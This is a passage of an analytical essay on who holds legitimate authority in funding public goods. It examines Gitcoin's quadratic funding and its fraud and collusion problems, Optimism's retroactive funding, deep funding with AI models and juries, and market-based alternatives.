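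Estimates of fraud at Gitcoin rose quickly. Bernardineli (2021) estimated in September that 6.4% of users were fake, with a plausible range of 3.6% to 9.3%, and that they cost only 0.61% of the funding. By December, in Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, the filters had flagged 27.9% of users and 21.7% of contributions. In the fourteenth round they flagged 35.8% of users, according to the *GR14 Governance Brief*.

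In the fourteenth round, the filters flagged about 1.6 times as many accounts as human evaluators would have, so a lot of honest people may have lost their influence over the pool. An election that removed a third of its voters on suspicion of fraud would cause an outcry, even if most of those removed turned out to be fake.

Some fake donors don't want to help the projects they support. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis* describes people who spread small donations over many projects, perhaps hoping for free tokens or trying to make an automated account look human. This makes it hard to know whom to punish. The software project Fileverse repeatedly received suspicious donations, and Gitcoin's reviewers at first let it stay because it might not have asked for them. According to *Fileverse Grant Deactivation*, a senior reviewer later deactivated its grant after seeing evidence they considered sufficient.

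Stricter identity checks would reduce the need for such decisions, but they also keep people out. Gitcoin gave donations more weight if the donor verified their identity in several ways. A later system, Gitcoin Passport, asked for social media accounts and a payment in tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). A retired nurse with neither would find it much easier to vote in a local election.

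Identity checks can't stop real people from colluding. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project, draw $1 million and share it out, making $9,000 each. A member who secretly contributes nothing still collects $9,801, so the scheme should fail if nobody can check who contributed. But friends who trust each other may not be tempted to cheat. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers another form of collusion, in which two projects ask their supporters to back both.

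One remedy is a secret ballot. Buterin proposed MACI, a cryptographic system that lets anyone check the result but prevents donors from proving to a third party how they gave. A briber then can't tell whether the bribe worked. Gitcoin used Privote, a MACI-based voting tool funded by the Ethereum Foundation, for the privacy section of its 24th main round (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). But secrecy also prevents donors from showing off their generosity and the public from seeing which donors supported a project.

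### The paid tweeter and the vote against

The fourth round produced Gitcoin's best-known controversy. The round had a $125,000 pool for technology and a new $75,000 pool for media. In the first few days, the leading media project was @antiprosynth, a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum and argued with supporters of Bitcoin. It was at one point on course for more than $20,000 in matching money, but other projects then attracted more donors and its match fell to $11,316. Buterin discussed the case in an essay that HackerNoon republished as *A Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 4*.

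Some people thought this was far too much for tweeting, which many others do for free. Buterin considered the reply that dozens of people had chosen to support the account with their own money. But he pointed out that Twitter accounts advertise themselves as they work, while a team of programmers has to find time for publicity. People who thought the account worthless also couldn't vote against it in the round and could only give money to its rivals.

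Buterin also raised a deeper objection, that tweets in favour of Ethereum may be good for its supporters but useless or harmful to everyone else, much as a government may see its own propaganda as a public service. The round's rules didn't favour Ethereum, and a promoter of Ethereum Classic, a rival blockchain, was due to get $24 from Ethereum's own sponsors. Buterin found nothing harmful in @antiprosynth's tactics, but he admitted he was biased.

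After the fifth round he reported a good answer to the complaint about overpayment. Some donors had meant their gifts as thanks for years of work, not as two months' salary. Once they felt they had given enough thanks, they moved on, and the account's total income fell from $13,813 to $5,350. A list of donations doesn't show these intentions, though, so newcomers might reasonably have concluded from the results that Ethereum needed more tweets.

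Buterin suggested letting people donate against a project. He explained in *Negative votes in quadratic funding* that this fits the mathematics because every positive number also has a negative square root, so an opponent's root can count as negative. If 20 people each gave $1 against project A, the sum of its roots would fall from 100 to 80 and its total from $10,000 to $6,400. People whom a project would harm could then pay to reduce its funding.

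Gitcoin allowed negative contributions in its fifth round and later wrote that the experiment "didn't fare well". Very few people used the option, so it hardly affected the results, but many people disliked it. Some deliberately donated to every project that had received a negative contribution. Many opponents said they would mind less if these contributions were hidden.

The donors' discomfort is understandable, since it is unpleasant to see that strangers have paid to hurt your project. Small communities often depend on avoiding such open hostility. But avoiding it left Gitcoin without a way for people to object inside the formula, and Buterin still thought Gitcoin needed some way to filter out bad projects. He had also suggested an appointed board that would remove them before the donors chose.

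### A formula for agreement between groups

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds, and six still complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. One said that donors have no time to read every description, so they choose the names they remember. But the same manager said that a loud project could win once or twice and would then lose support if it didn't deliver. Another round's organisers had heard people call it a "shill fest", according to *Beyond QF quadratic funding*.

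In late 2023, Gitcoin introduced a formula that gives larger subsidies to projects supported by different kinds of people. The software groups donors by the projects they support. It then compares two groups at a time, ignoring anyone who belongs to both, and raises a project's subsidy only if people in each group have given to it. If everyone who gave to project A had given to nothing else, A would get no subsidy. If half of A's donors had also given to project B and the other half to project C, A would get a subsidy because people from two otherwise different groups had supported it.

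All eight managers preferred the new formula for distributing money. Of the next 38 rounds, 32 used it, alone or with the old one, and these rounds gave away about $4 million. This is good evidence that the people who run rounds like it. It is weaker evidence that the formula is fair, because the sample was small, the researchers had designed it themselves, and nobody interviewed the projects that lost money. The formula also did better in their simulations, but these included only 25 imaginary donors and a single public good.

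The new formula also has drawbacks. If many people independently conclude that the same few projects are the best, their agreement counts for less because their donations look coordinated. Half the managers worried that projects and donors would have less reason to take part. Round managers can choose either formula or blend the two, so they, rather than the donors, make the political choice of whether broad agreement or sheer numbers should matter more.

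### What authority the donors have

In *The Civilizational Stakes*, Owocki (2026) calls quadratic funding "democratic resource allocation among strangers" and describes mechanisms like it as the governance part of d/acc. He considers Gitcoin's rounds a rehearsal for larger problems such as climate change, and says people can safely learn from a failed round.

Quadratic funding is more open than a donor choosing alone. The sponsor commits to accepting a result it may dislike, such as paying a rival's promoter $24. Thousands of people take part, and anyone can check the arithmetic when the donations are public. The results of one round are also easy to correct in the next. Buterin noted that every project starts again from zero, which makes it harder for an early favourite to become entrenched.

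But sponsors make the most important decisions before the first donation, because they choose what each pool is for. Gitcoin's twelfth round had separate pools for longevity research, climate change and digital advocacy, according to *A Vision for A Pluralistic Civilizational Scale Infrastructure for funding Public Goods*. A donor could choose between two longevity projects but couldn't move the sponsor's money from longevity to hospital ventilation. Longevity is one of the less obviously defensive items on Buterin's list, so the public might have wanted to make that choice itself.

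Other people then decide which projects qualify. *FDD*, a description of the Gitcoin group that handled fraud and eligibility, says that one of its teams set and enforced the criteria for grants while another removed suspected fake donors. Buterin and colleagues had expected something like this, since a philanthropist is unlikely to pay for just any project. Such restrictions are normal, and every election has rules about who can stand. But voters can usually dismiss the legislators who write those rules, while Gitcoin's donors can't dismiss a sponsor.

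The donors aren't a cross-section of the public either, because they need spare money, a digital wallet and enough confidence to use it. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, observes in his introduction to Buterin's essay collection *Proof of Stake* that Ethereum excludes people who can't or won't trade "risky internet money", but has also led to new and unusually inclusive ways of sharing power. Both are true of Gitcoin. A programmer in Lagos with a wallet could influence how a pool is divided, which no Western foundation would have offered, but a neighbour without a wallet couldn't.

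This matters less when the donors are also the users. Ethereum's programmers know which software they rely on, and a bad choice mostly harms them. But the fifth round, held early in the Covid pandemic, added a pool for public health. Some of the biggest recipients worked on ventilators, masks and test kits. Buterin warned that quadratic funding would probably work worse for this pool, because Ethereum's supporters are experts in what Ethereum needs but not in medical care.

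Quadratic funding gives the least influence to people whom a project might harm. In 2022 the American government sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder stolen money. It lifted the sanctions in 2025, and many people still defend the tool as a way to protect ordinary users' privacy. The funding round that rewarded Tornado Cash measured how much its supporters valued that privacy. Future victims of theft had no vote, and most could not have known that the round would affect them.

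Donors have good authority to divide a sponsor's gift among projects that mainly affect the donors themselves. Their choice can also give a city or a health service useful evidence about what people value, but it can't authorise the city to install a technology. Even if 5,000 donors supported a new air sensor for schools, the parents and teachers would still be entitled to refuse it.

### Which public, and what good

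Some of the confusion comes from the term "public goods". In economics, the term describes how people can use something, not whether it benefits them, so propaganda on an open website fits the definition quite well.

*Positive Sum Worlds*, an essay by Other Internet, a research group that studies online communities, argues that people in crypto had borrowed the term "public goods" without saying who the public was or who decided what was good for it. A blockchain may be open to everyone and still serve mainly the people who own its tokens. People also need shared values to agree on what counts as good. The essay gives the example of our preference for a public park over a public car park, which is hard to explain by looking only at whether visitors can get in.

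Quadratic funding appears to avoid the problem by letting people show their values through donations. Other Internet replies that people discover shared values through discussion, not by privately revealing their preferences. This is persuasive for a subject like longevity, where somebody might change their mind after hearing from a nurse or a disabled person. It is less persuasive for a repair to widely used software, which needs little debate about values. The essay proposes judging projects by how far they benefit people outside the group that pays, a standard by which a Covid test would do well and @antiprosynth would do badly.

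Buterin later grew dissatisfied with the term too, and in his 2025 essay *We should talk less about public goods funding*, he proposed focusing on open-source projects instead.

### Schneider and Buterin on economics and politics

Schneider had made a broader version of this criticism in *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*. Cryptoeconomics combines cryptography and financial incentives to guide what people do. Schneider admires much of what it has achieved but argues that a community can't govern itself by incentives alone. He thinks markets need rules from institutions where people discuss the common good and take part as citizens rather than token owners.

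One of Schneider's examples is Kleros, a kind of online court. In December 2020 it had to decide whether Joe Biden had won the American presidential election, so that a prediction market could pay out. The jurors staked tokens and could earn a reward for voting with the majority. They got the answer right, but they didn't deliberate, and no one reminded them of their civic duty, as a judge would with an ordinary jury. He thinks systems built this way have trouble drawing on motives like duty and sacrifice, which most political institutions depend on.

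Schneider also worries that where power follows token holdings, the rich can use their power to become richer. Quadratic methods can reduce this problem but are more vulnerable to fake accounts. He also worries that incentives inside a system won't reflect damage outside it, such as the pollution from Bitcoin's electricity use, unless someone deliberately builds that in. Companies have similar faults, but governments can tax and regulate them. Schneider thinks politics may be needed only at a few important points, where it can correct the rest, rather than in every app.

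Buterin, who had commented on a draft of Schneider's paper, replied in the 2021 essay *On Nathan Schneider on the limits of cryptoeconomics*. He agreed with much of the paper but described the problem differently. He argued that finance tends to emerge in any system that does nothing to prevent collusion. If people can sell their influence, it will end up with whoever pays the most, even if the designers intended otherwise. A community that wants politics rather than finance therefore needs ways to recognise individual people and stop them from selling their votes.

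This is a good reply to Schneider's point about wealth, and it explains why Buterin cares so much about identity checks and MACI. Secret ballots were an important reform in ordinary elections for similar reasons. The reply does less to meet Schneider's other concerns. Even if a system gave each person one account and kept every donation secret, its members might never discuss what they were trying to achieve. They could also agree in good faith to fund something that harmed people outside the system.

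Gitcoin's history mostly supports Schneider. In the fourth round, a participant, Richard Burton, offered rewards to people who donated. A Gitcoin staff member had approved the idea without realising that it could distort the results. Gitcoin then had to decide which favours were acceptable, and it allowed informal thanks but no money or products. Buterin thought the rule was reasonable, but he was uneasy that it made Gitcoin a "central arbiter" and weakened its credible neutrality, its ability to show that it didn't favour anyone. People also had to decide what counted as a fake donor and how large a share of the pool one project could take. The formula did not remove these political decisions, and Gitcoin's staff and volunteers ended up making most of them.

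### Where Gitcoin's legitimacy comes from

By 2026 Gitcoin's founder, Owocki, was also questioning its legitimacy. He wrote in *TEMP CHECK* that this legitimacy was declining and that the market Gitcoin served had almost completely disappeared between 2024 and 2026. Using the six sources of legitimacy in Buterin's 2021 essay, he concluded that Gitcoin relied mainly on continuity and its established procedures. He admitted that much of this depended on him. He had picked the first "transitionary stewards", who were helping to run Gitcoin during the change, and much of their voting power came from tokens delegated by him or people around him.

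Gitcoin's founder plans to shift power the following year to a "trust graph", which would give people influence according to the trust they had earned, under rules that anyone could inspect. He would consider the plan a success if "the trust graph can outvote me". This would make Gitcoin more accountable to its members. But if the graph includes only people who already know Gitcoin, it could outvote him and still leave out everyone at the schools and hospitals that Gitcoin's grants might affect.

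Owocki's forum is also considering a 2026 proposal, *Plurality of public goods*, that could help with this by taking quadratic funding to cities. Matching pools of perhaps $25,000 to $100,000 each would support local projects and businesses. A city already has a defined public and an elected council, which could set the criteria, hear objections and let residents divide the money. This is close to the arrangement Schneider recommends. However, the proposal doesn't assign the council this role, and it leaves open for the forum to discuss whether local projects are the right aim and whether quadratic funding suits them at all.

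A Taiwanese group that takes part in Gitcoin's rounds answered that it had chosen not to teach local people quadratic funding. It raises money through the international rounds and then follows local practice. At its events, people use a printed sheet of QR codes to vote in person on where the money should go.

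## Expert juries and AI models as allocators

Quadratic funding tends to reward projects that many people have already heard of. In *d/acc*, Buterin worries about less visible projects, such as a small piece of code that one volunteer maintains and many other programs need. He discusses two schemes that rely on fewer, more knowledgeable people. Optimism, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum, has a group of voters reward projects for what they have already achieved. Deep funding, Buterin's own more recent idea, puts a limited number of questions to a jury and uses AI models to extend the answers to thousands of projects.

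### Optimism's badgeholders

Optimism funds projects retroactively, paying them for the good they seem to have done. The scheme was founded on the idea that people agree more easily about the past than about the future. It would suit a funder of virus tests, who could wait to see which test caught an outbreak instead of guessing which laboratory will succeed. But somebody has to pay the laboratory in the meantime, so the scheme favours people with savings or an investor.

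Optimism calls the voters badgeholders. They vote in its Citizens' House, where each person has one vote, while owners of its token, OP, decide questions about the network in a separate Token House. Optimism distributed more than 71 million OP through badgeholders' votes over four rounds, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues.

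Judging was hard even in hindsight, and the rules kept changing. The first round's 24 badgeholders couldn't tell how much more one project had achieved than another. By the third round, voters had more to assess than they could take in. Optimism therefore based the fourth round on measurements, which reduced the work but, as dwddao and colleagues note, introduced a selection bias.

Measurements of software use show how such a bias can arise. For Optimism's Season 7 round for developer tools, Open Source Observer traced which established projects used each tool, and could credit a tool only if its package pointed to a public online code repository. Such links are hard for a badgeholder's friend to fake, but this method misses a tutorial that taught thousands of programmers, because a tutorial has no package to trace.

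Buterin thinks expert voting makes popularity matter less but close personal ties to the voters matter more. He gives no cases, but the numbers make it plausible. A friend who is one of 24 badgeholders has about 4% of the vote, far more influence than one of Gitcoin's 12,000 donors has. dwddao and colleagues also worry about evaluators who stand to gain from the result. They cite tobacco research, where they say industry-funded studies were 90 times more likely to find no harm.

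One protection is to pay each project the median, or middle, amount that voters propose. Suppose five badgeholders think a project deserves 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 tokens. The average is 26 and the median is 10. If the highest voter is a friend of the project and raises the 100 to 1,000, the average jumps to 206 but the median stays at 10. But median voting also discounts high votes made for good reasons. Under median voting, the top 1% of projects received only six times as much as the median project.

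Retroactive funding can reward success but can't penalise harm. A laboratory whose risky experiment led to a useful vaccine could collect a payment, while one whose experiment leaked a virus would only go unpaid. People who expect such payments therefore have a reason to take risks with other people's safety. This is a small defect for programming tools but a serious one in biology, which d/acc supporters also want to speed up.

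### How deep funding works

Deep funding starts with a graph of which projects depend on which. A goal, such as the success of Ethereum, sits at the top. Arrows lead from the goal to the main projects, and from each of these to the software it uses. Each arrow's weight is the share of credit that the project it points to deserves, and the weights on the arrows leaving any one point add up to 1. Each main project also has an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, suggest a score of 0.2 for the Brave browser, which builds on Google's Chromium, and 0.8 for the programming language Solidity.

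Each project's weight determines its share of the money. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' update on a $350,000 round at Gitcoin, gives the example of go-ethereum, a program that runs Ethereum. With a weight of 0.1, it would receive $35,000, and if its originality score were 0.8, it would keep $28,000 of that and pass $7,000 to the software it depends on.

Jurors supply the human judgment. They look at two projects, say which contributed more to a third, and estimate how many times more. Buterin prefers such narrow questions to asking what a project is worth to humanity, because people answer broad questions badly. In a study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000.

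No jury could compare thousands of projects in this way, so anyone may enter an AI model that proposes weights for the whole graph. *Distilled Human Judgment*, by an organiser at the Ethereum Foundation, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but can grade only 100. Several models grade all 1,000, and the model whose grades best match the teacher's on those 100 is used to grade the rest. Since the models have no information about which assignments the teacher graded, they need to grade all of them carefully.

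The last step has changed over time. Buterin's design combines the models into whatever mixture best fits the jury's answers. In the main trial, the organisers used a single winner's weights. In the $350,000 round, they used a prediction market, where people and their models trade tokens whose final value depends on the jurors' answers. The market price of a project's token sets its grant.

### A small case

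*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, by duemelin, an entrant in the trial contest, describes the scoring rule. For each comparison, the organisers take the natural logarithms of the juror's ratio and the model's ratio and square the difference. The model with the lowest average squared difference does best. Using logarithms puts "three times as valuable" and "a third as valuable" equally far from a tie.

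Suppose a juror rates project A three times as valuable as project B. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split between A and B | 80/20 | 60/40 |
| Ratio of A to B | 4 | 1.5 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Distance from the juror | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Squared error | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Model 1 wins. If the sponsor has $10,000 for these two projects, A gets $8,000.

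If a second juror joins who thinks B is twice as valuable as A, the result changes. Model 1 is far from this answer, so its average error rises to 2.20, compared with 0.84 for Model 2. Model 2 now wins, and A gets $6,000. Neither model has changed, so whoever decides whether to count the second juror's answer also decides where $2,000 goes.

For the market, the organisers replaced squared errors with Huber loss, which squares small errors but lets the penalty for large ones grow only in proportion to their size, so extreme answers have less influence on the result. David Gasquez writes in his notes, *Deep Funding*, that the choice of formula has a very large effect on what projects receive, and that the organisers need a clearer process for who chooses it and why. In a pilot that used Huber loss, the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% of the total, which jurors didn't find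 reasonable.

### What the trials found

Buterin committed more than $170,000 to the software projects in the first pilot, and model builders competed for another $30,000. *Deep Funding Jury Analysis (2025)*, by a volunteer on the project, examines 611 answers that 51 jurors gave between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors compared the same pair of main projects, they picked the same winner 63% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on the more varied software further down the graph.

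Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63% agreement isn't impressive. That figure also comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 74%. The 89% figure comes from 28 pairs. The jurors did well when the answer was fairly obvious, but the largest grants depend on the comparisons they found hard.

The volunteer also found little sign that jurors who thought for longer decided better, and suggested asking jurors for more answers, more quickly. This suggestion goes further than the data support, because nobody knows the right answers and the analysis can only compare jurors with one another. Two jurors may agree quickly because they have both heard of the same project.

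The organisers then ran a trial with 45 repositories. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the payout list, records 629 comparisons from about 40 jurors. Allan Niemerg, who later built a new app for the jury, analysed the trial data and describes the problems in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. 40% of the time, jurors disagreed about which project should rank higher. They also exaggerated, typically rating one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool. After Niemerg reconciled this with the other answers, Solidity was due about a quarter of all the money, which the juror had no way of seeing.

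With so little data, small administrative choices can change who wins. A team from Bhutan complained in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that the organisers had promised to split each juror's answers two to one between training and test data, but one juror's answers were split eight to two and another's about evenly. The team didn't accuse anyone of arranging this, but thought a neutral mechanism should leave no room for that suspicion.

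Models can predict what funders will do. In an earlier Gitcoin challenge, entrants had 36 hours to forecast how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 models had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. But a model can predict well by learning which projects the funders like, including any they like for bad reasons. Gasquez points out that deep funding still has no measure of success beyond agreement with the jury.

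Projects also have an incentive to manipulate the market. When the organisers wrote their update, traders had placed only about $1,500 of trades in a market that would divide $350,000. A project that pushed its own weight from 1% to 2% would gain $3,500, so it could lose several hundred dollars on the trades and still come out ahead. The organisers expect other traders to profit by correcting such moves, but this requires other traders to take part. Gitcoin's *About This Round* allows an evaluator's judgment to override the market if somebody seems to be manipulating it, which would return the decision to the jury.

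### Who appoints the jury

The trial used invited jurors, but anyone with an ENS name (a readable name for an Ethereum account) could take part in the $350,000 round. Buterin helped publicise the new app, yet only about 50 people logged in and about 20 finished. Most of the answers came from people whom the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, had contacted personally. Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle was motivation, since busy experts had little reason to do unpaid work.

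A "meta jury" of Mehta, Conor Svenson and Andrew Coathup then decides which answers count, and any two of them can vote to add somebody. Mehta runs the round with two others. Svenson and Coathup belong to the Dev Tools Guild, some of whose repositories were among the 44 that the organisers carried over from the trial without new checks. The organisers also added deep funding's own repository by hand. In the trial, the last of the 45 places had gone to the app that handled the payments.

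There is no evidence that any of the three has favoured a project. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap, acknowledge that the meta jury holds significant power, and have asked for advice on how to design it. They have been more open about this than most grant committees. But the worked case shows how much the power to accept or reject a single answer can be worth, and people with projects in the round shouldn't have that power.

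Niemerg would make each of the 98 projects provide an evaluator before it could receive money. This would solve the shortage of evaluators and bring in people who know the software, but nearly every juror would have a project in the competition. Barring jurors from judging their own project or its close rivals would help, although in a field this small it might exclude the best-informed people.

The designers also disagree about whether jurors should be anonymous. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities while the market is open, so that traders try to predict a project's value instead of the jurors' prejudices. Gasquez wants jurors to be named publicly so that they have a reputation to protect. The organisers could largely address both concerns by publishing the names and answers when the round ends.

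### AI models that advise their own judges

Niemerg's app shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI model's opinion of which project in a pair is more valuable. Jurors liked the summaries, and one called them the best part of the app. But to avoid promotional language, Niemerg had adjusted each summary to the project's estimated rank, using weights Gasquez had produced. He also instructed the model to depart from those weights in fewer than 10% of its recommendations.

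Gasquez's files had already supplied the winning weights in the trial. The organisers then used the winning model to pick 80 of the 201 new candidates and to set the market's opening prices. One contestant's work influenced which projects could compete, where their prices started and what advice the jurors saw. It had this influence because it was good and available, and Gasquez is also one of the scheme's sharpest critics. Still, this arrangement falls short of the open competition that was supposed to stop any single model from dominating.

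The problem is greater further down the graph, where the jurors are programmers judging the software that their own project uses. An AI model fills in the weights first, and the jurors correct the ones they disagree with, perhaps four to seven entries. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, describes treating these weights as the strongest clue to the jury's answers, because most jurors would probably change only a few. This is a clever way to win, but it rewards one model for copying another. The organisers could measure how much influence the jurors have by hiding the suggested weights from a random half of them and comparing the two groups' answers.

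### Who sets the question

Jurors were asked how much each project had contributed to Ethereum. However good their judgment, those who thought the money would do more good in hospital software had no way to say so. Entrants were also bound by the jurors' view, and one judge in the trial contest criticised a team for trying to "do better" than the jurors, since the purpose was to imitate them.

*Distilled Human Judgment* also proposes using the method inside companies. Executives would make some decisions themselves, including whom to promote or lay off, and the models that best matched those decisions would make the rest. The models' decisions might closely match the executives' wishes, but employees would have no more say than before. A d/acc fund would face the same problem if it asked jurors which project had contributed most to pandemic defence. The jurors' answers couldn't show whether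 the public would rather spend the money on sick pay, or whether it considered one of the projects too dangerous.

The list of eligible projects narrows the choice further. *A Roadmap for Funding Ethereum’s Open Source Infrastructure* argues that a strict list matters far more than exact weights, because errors in the weights do little harm if every listed project is useful. This is sensible, but it means much of the important work happens before the jury meets. In replies to the proposal, one researcher objected that a graph of existing code can only fund past work, and another reader said it misses testers, teachers and community organisers.

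The roadmap would begin with "broad listening", in which people use tools such as pol.is to discuss what deserves support. The proposed participants are Ethereum's developers and the communities around its applications, although the method could let a wider group set the goal. Will Ruddick, who founded the Grassroots Economics Foundation, first asked in his reply to dwddao and colleagues who "the public" was. He wrote that public goods where he lives are things like running water and open clinics.

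The five questions give these answers for the two schemes:

| | Optimism's retroactive funding | Deep funding |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Optimism, through each round's rules and measurements | The organisers, who choose the goal, the scoring formula and most of the eligibility rules |
| Who allocates the money? | Badgeholders, with measurements since the fourth round | Models and traders, scored against answers that the meta jury accepts |
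| Who is affected and can object? | Users of the projects, who vote only if they hold a badge | Users of the projects, who can comment or become evaluators but can't change the goal |
| Can the choice be reversed? | Later rounds can pay differently | Weights can change each round, and others can build a rival graph |
| Who answers for mistakes? | Nobody pays a penalty for a bad award | Traders lose money if they predict the jury badly, but jurors lose nothing |

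In *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+*, Owocki argues that deep funding creates accountability automatically, because payments stop when people stop using a project. This makes projects answerable to their users, but it gives no recourse to people harmed by a project that remains popular. Traders also profit from correctly predicting the jury's decisions, even when the jury is careless.

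### A jury drawn by lot

Drawing jurors by lot would fix the appointment process, because Mehta would no longer have to recruit people he could reach and projects wouldn't know in advance whom to befriend. A large enough jury would also be likely to include minorities. If 10% of the population has a disability that makes masks hard to use, a random jury of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.5% for a jury of 50.

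Who serves on a jury chosen by lottery depends on the list the names are drawn from. A lottery among Ethereum's programmers would reduce the influence of friendship but produce a jury of programmers. If the money will pay for sewage tests in a city, the list should contain the city's residents. People can also decline, and experience with the app suggests that many would. Unless the fund pays jurors properly and helps them attend, the jury will again be made up of enthusiasts.

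Residents chosen at random would be poor judges of which of two Ethereum programs matters more. They would have to rely heavily on the AI summaries, and therefore on the rankings behind them. They would be much better at deciding what the fund should value, the kind of question that public bodies have put to citizens' panels drawn by lot. For example, fifty residents could decide how much privacy to give up for an earlier warning of an outbreak, and specialists could then compare the tests by that standard.

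Choosing jurors by lottery wouldn't stop the organisers from writing a loaded question, leaving a project off the list or choosing a formula that suits them. The fund would have to let the jury change the question, and would have to commit to the jury's answer before seeing it. Even then, the jurors would resemble the residents, but the residents wouldn't have elected them and couldn't vote them out.

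## Markets and many independent funders as a substitute for a vote

Some people who want faster technological progress think that no single body should decide for everybody, not even a jury drawn by lot. They would leave the choice to markets, where millions of buyers decide for themselves, or to many independent funders, none strong enough to impose a choice on the rest. Because no buyer or funder would decide alone, none would need a mandate.

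### What buyers can decide

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls the market economy a "discovery machine". Sellers try things out, buyers accept or refuse them, and prices show everyone what is scarce. A trade takes place only if both sides expect to gain. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about what people need is scattered among them and that a central planner could never collect it all.

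Markets can also serve minorities better than votes do. If a town voted on which scissors to buy for everyone, left-handed people would lose, but a shop can stock both kinds. Letting people buy the messaging app or home air purifier they like is better than holding a vote.

Andreessen doesn't expect buyers to choose everything. He says a market economy creates the wealth to pay for things like basic research, welfare programmes and national defence. Somebody still has to decide how to spend that wealth, and several technologies that d/acc favours, such as missile interceptors and early vaccine research, fall into these categories.

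Buterin's reply, that the pursuit of profit won't find the right directions automatically, is easiest to defend by looking at how products are funded and who can buy them. Buyers can choose only among products that exist, and investors decide much earlier which ones those will be. A venture capital firm like Andreessen's rejects most of the companies that approach it, and the public never sees what they would have made. Investors lose money if they misjudge what buyers want, which gives buyers some influence over them, but only people who can pay have that influence.

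The drug eflornithine shows how much it matters that market demand depends on what people can pay. It treats sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that kills people in rural Africa, and its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients were too poor for it to be profitable. In 2000 another company began selling the same substance to Americans as a cream for unwanted facial hair. Production of the medicine resumed after Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization pressed the manufacturer, which agreed to donate supplies.

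A trade can also hurt people who take no part in it. When a farmer buys antibiotics to make pigs grow faster, both the farmer and the seller benefit. But if bacteria in the pigs become resistant, a patient in a distant hospital may die of an infection that the drugs used to cure.

Markets also don't reliably pay for the new antibiotics that this patient needs. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve because heavy use breeds resistance, so these drugs earn very little. Yet they protect everyone who might one day need them, including people who never pay. Nielsen observes that safety and security are often public goods of this kind, which markets undersupply. England's health service, a public body, has begun paying a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, however few doses it uses. This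 is one good answer to Nielsen's question about how to make safety more profitable.

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". But the same figure helps explain why people don't build some useful defences. Suppose a virus sensor would cost $50 million to develop and bring the public $1 billion in benefits. An inventor who expected to capture 2% would earn $20 million and lose $30 million. A video game that also cost $50 million might be worth only $200 million to its players, but if its maker kept half of that, it would make a $50 million profit. An investor would choose the game, although the sensor would do five times as much good.

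Andreessen also believes that markets prevent monopolies. Buterin thinks many markets naturally produce them, and his experience with Ethereum supports him. The network is safer if its operators use several programs, but one program, Prysm, once had more than 70% of its part of the network. Its share fell below 45% after people campaigned for the alternatives. Nielsen also agrees with Buterin, because he thinks information businesses are often "winner-take-all or winner-take-most". A buyer's freedom to refuse is worth much less when there is only one seller.

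### How early money shapes a later market

Public and private funders can change which products buyers eventually see. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu, who regards technology as a political choice, and three colleagues modelled an economy that uses clean and dirty energy. Researchers in the model work on whichever pays better. This is usually the more advanced technology, because it has more customers and each improvement starts from a higher level. It therefore attracts more research and moves further ahead, even if people would eventually be better off with the other one. A subsidy can redirect the researchers, and it needs to last only until the weaker technology has caught up.

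A simplified version shows why timing matters. Suppose dirty energy has a quality of 150 and clean energy 100. A year of research improves a technology by 10%, and researchers work on the better one unless a subsidy pays them to switch. Without a subsidy, nobody ever works on clean energy. If a subsidy moves all the researchers to clean energy now, its quality reaches 161 after five years. It is then better than dirty energy, so they keep working on it without further payment. If the subsidy starts five years later, dirty energy has already reached 242, and clean energy needs ten years of research to overtake it.

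Brian Arthur's account of lock-in dealt mainly with buyers following other buyers. In Acemoglu's model, researchers pursue profit and build on their predecessors' work, so a technology can fall behind a rival before many people have bought either. There is evidence for this from the car industry. Philippe Aghion, who worked on the model, and other colleagues found in a 2016 paper that car companies patented more clean technology when fuel prices were higher, and that companies with a history of patenting dirty technology tended to keep doing so.

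The effect is strongest when technologies are close substitutes, such as two designs of air filter. Other technologies make each other more valuable. A better test for a virus, for example, lets doctors find out sooner who needs treatment, so funding the test may also draw researchers to work on a treatment.

This is encouraging for d/acc, because a temporary grant at the right moment could have a large effect, but it weakens the claim that buyers decide. Schools that buy an air filter because a donor's money put it ahead have chosen sensibly, but they haven't endorsed the donor's decision to leave a rival filter undeveloped, so their purchases don't give the donor a mandate for that decision.

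Acemoglu also argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) that markets explore too few alternatives. A technology may become valuable only when tastes or circumstances change, and by then someone else may have improved on it and taken the profit. He thinks researchers with different interests and ideas can partly correct this, because some will pursue unprofitable lines of research anyway. A variety of donors might help in the same way.

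### Many independent centres

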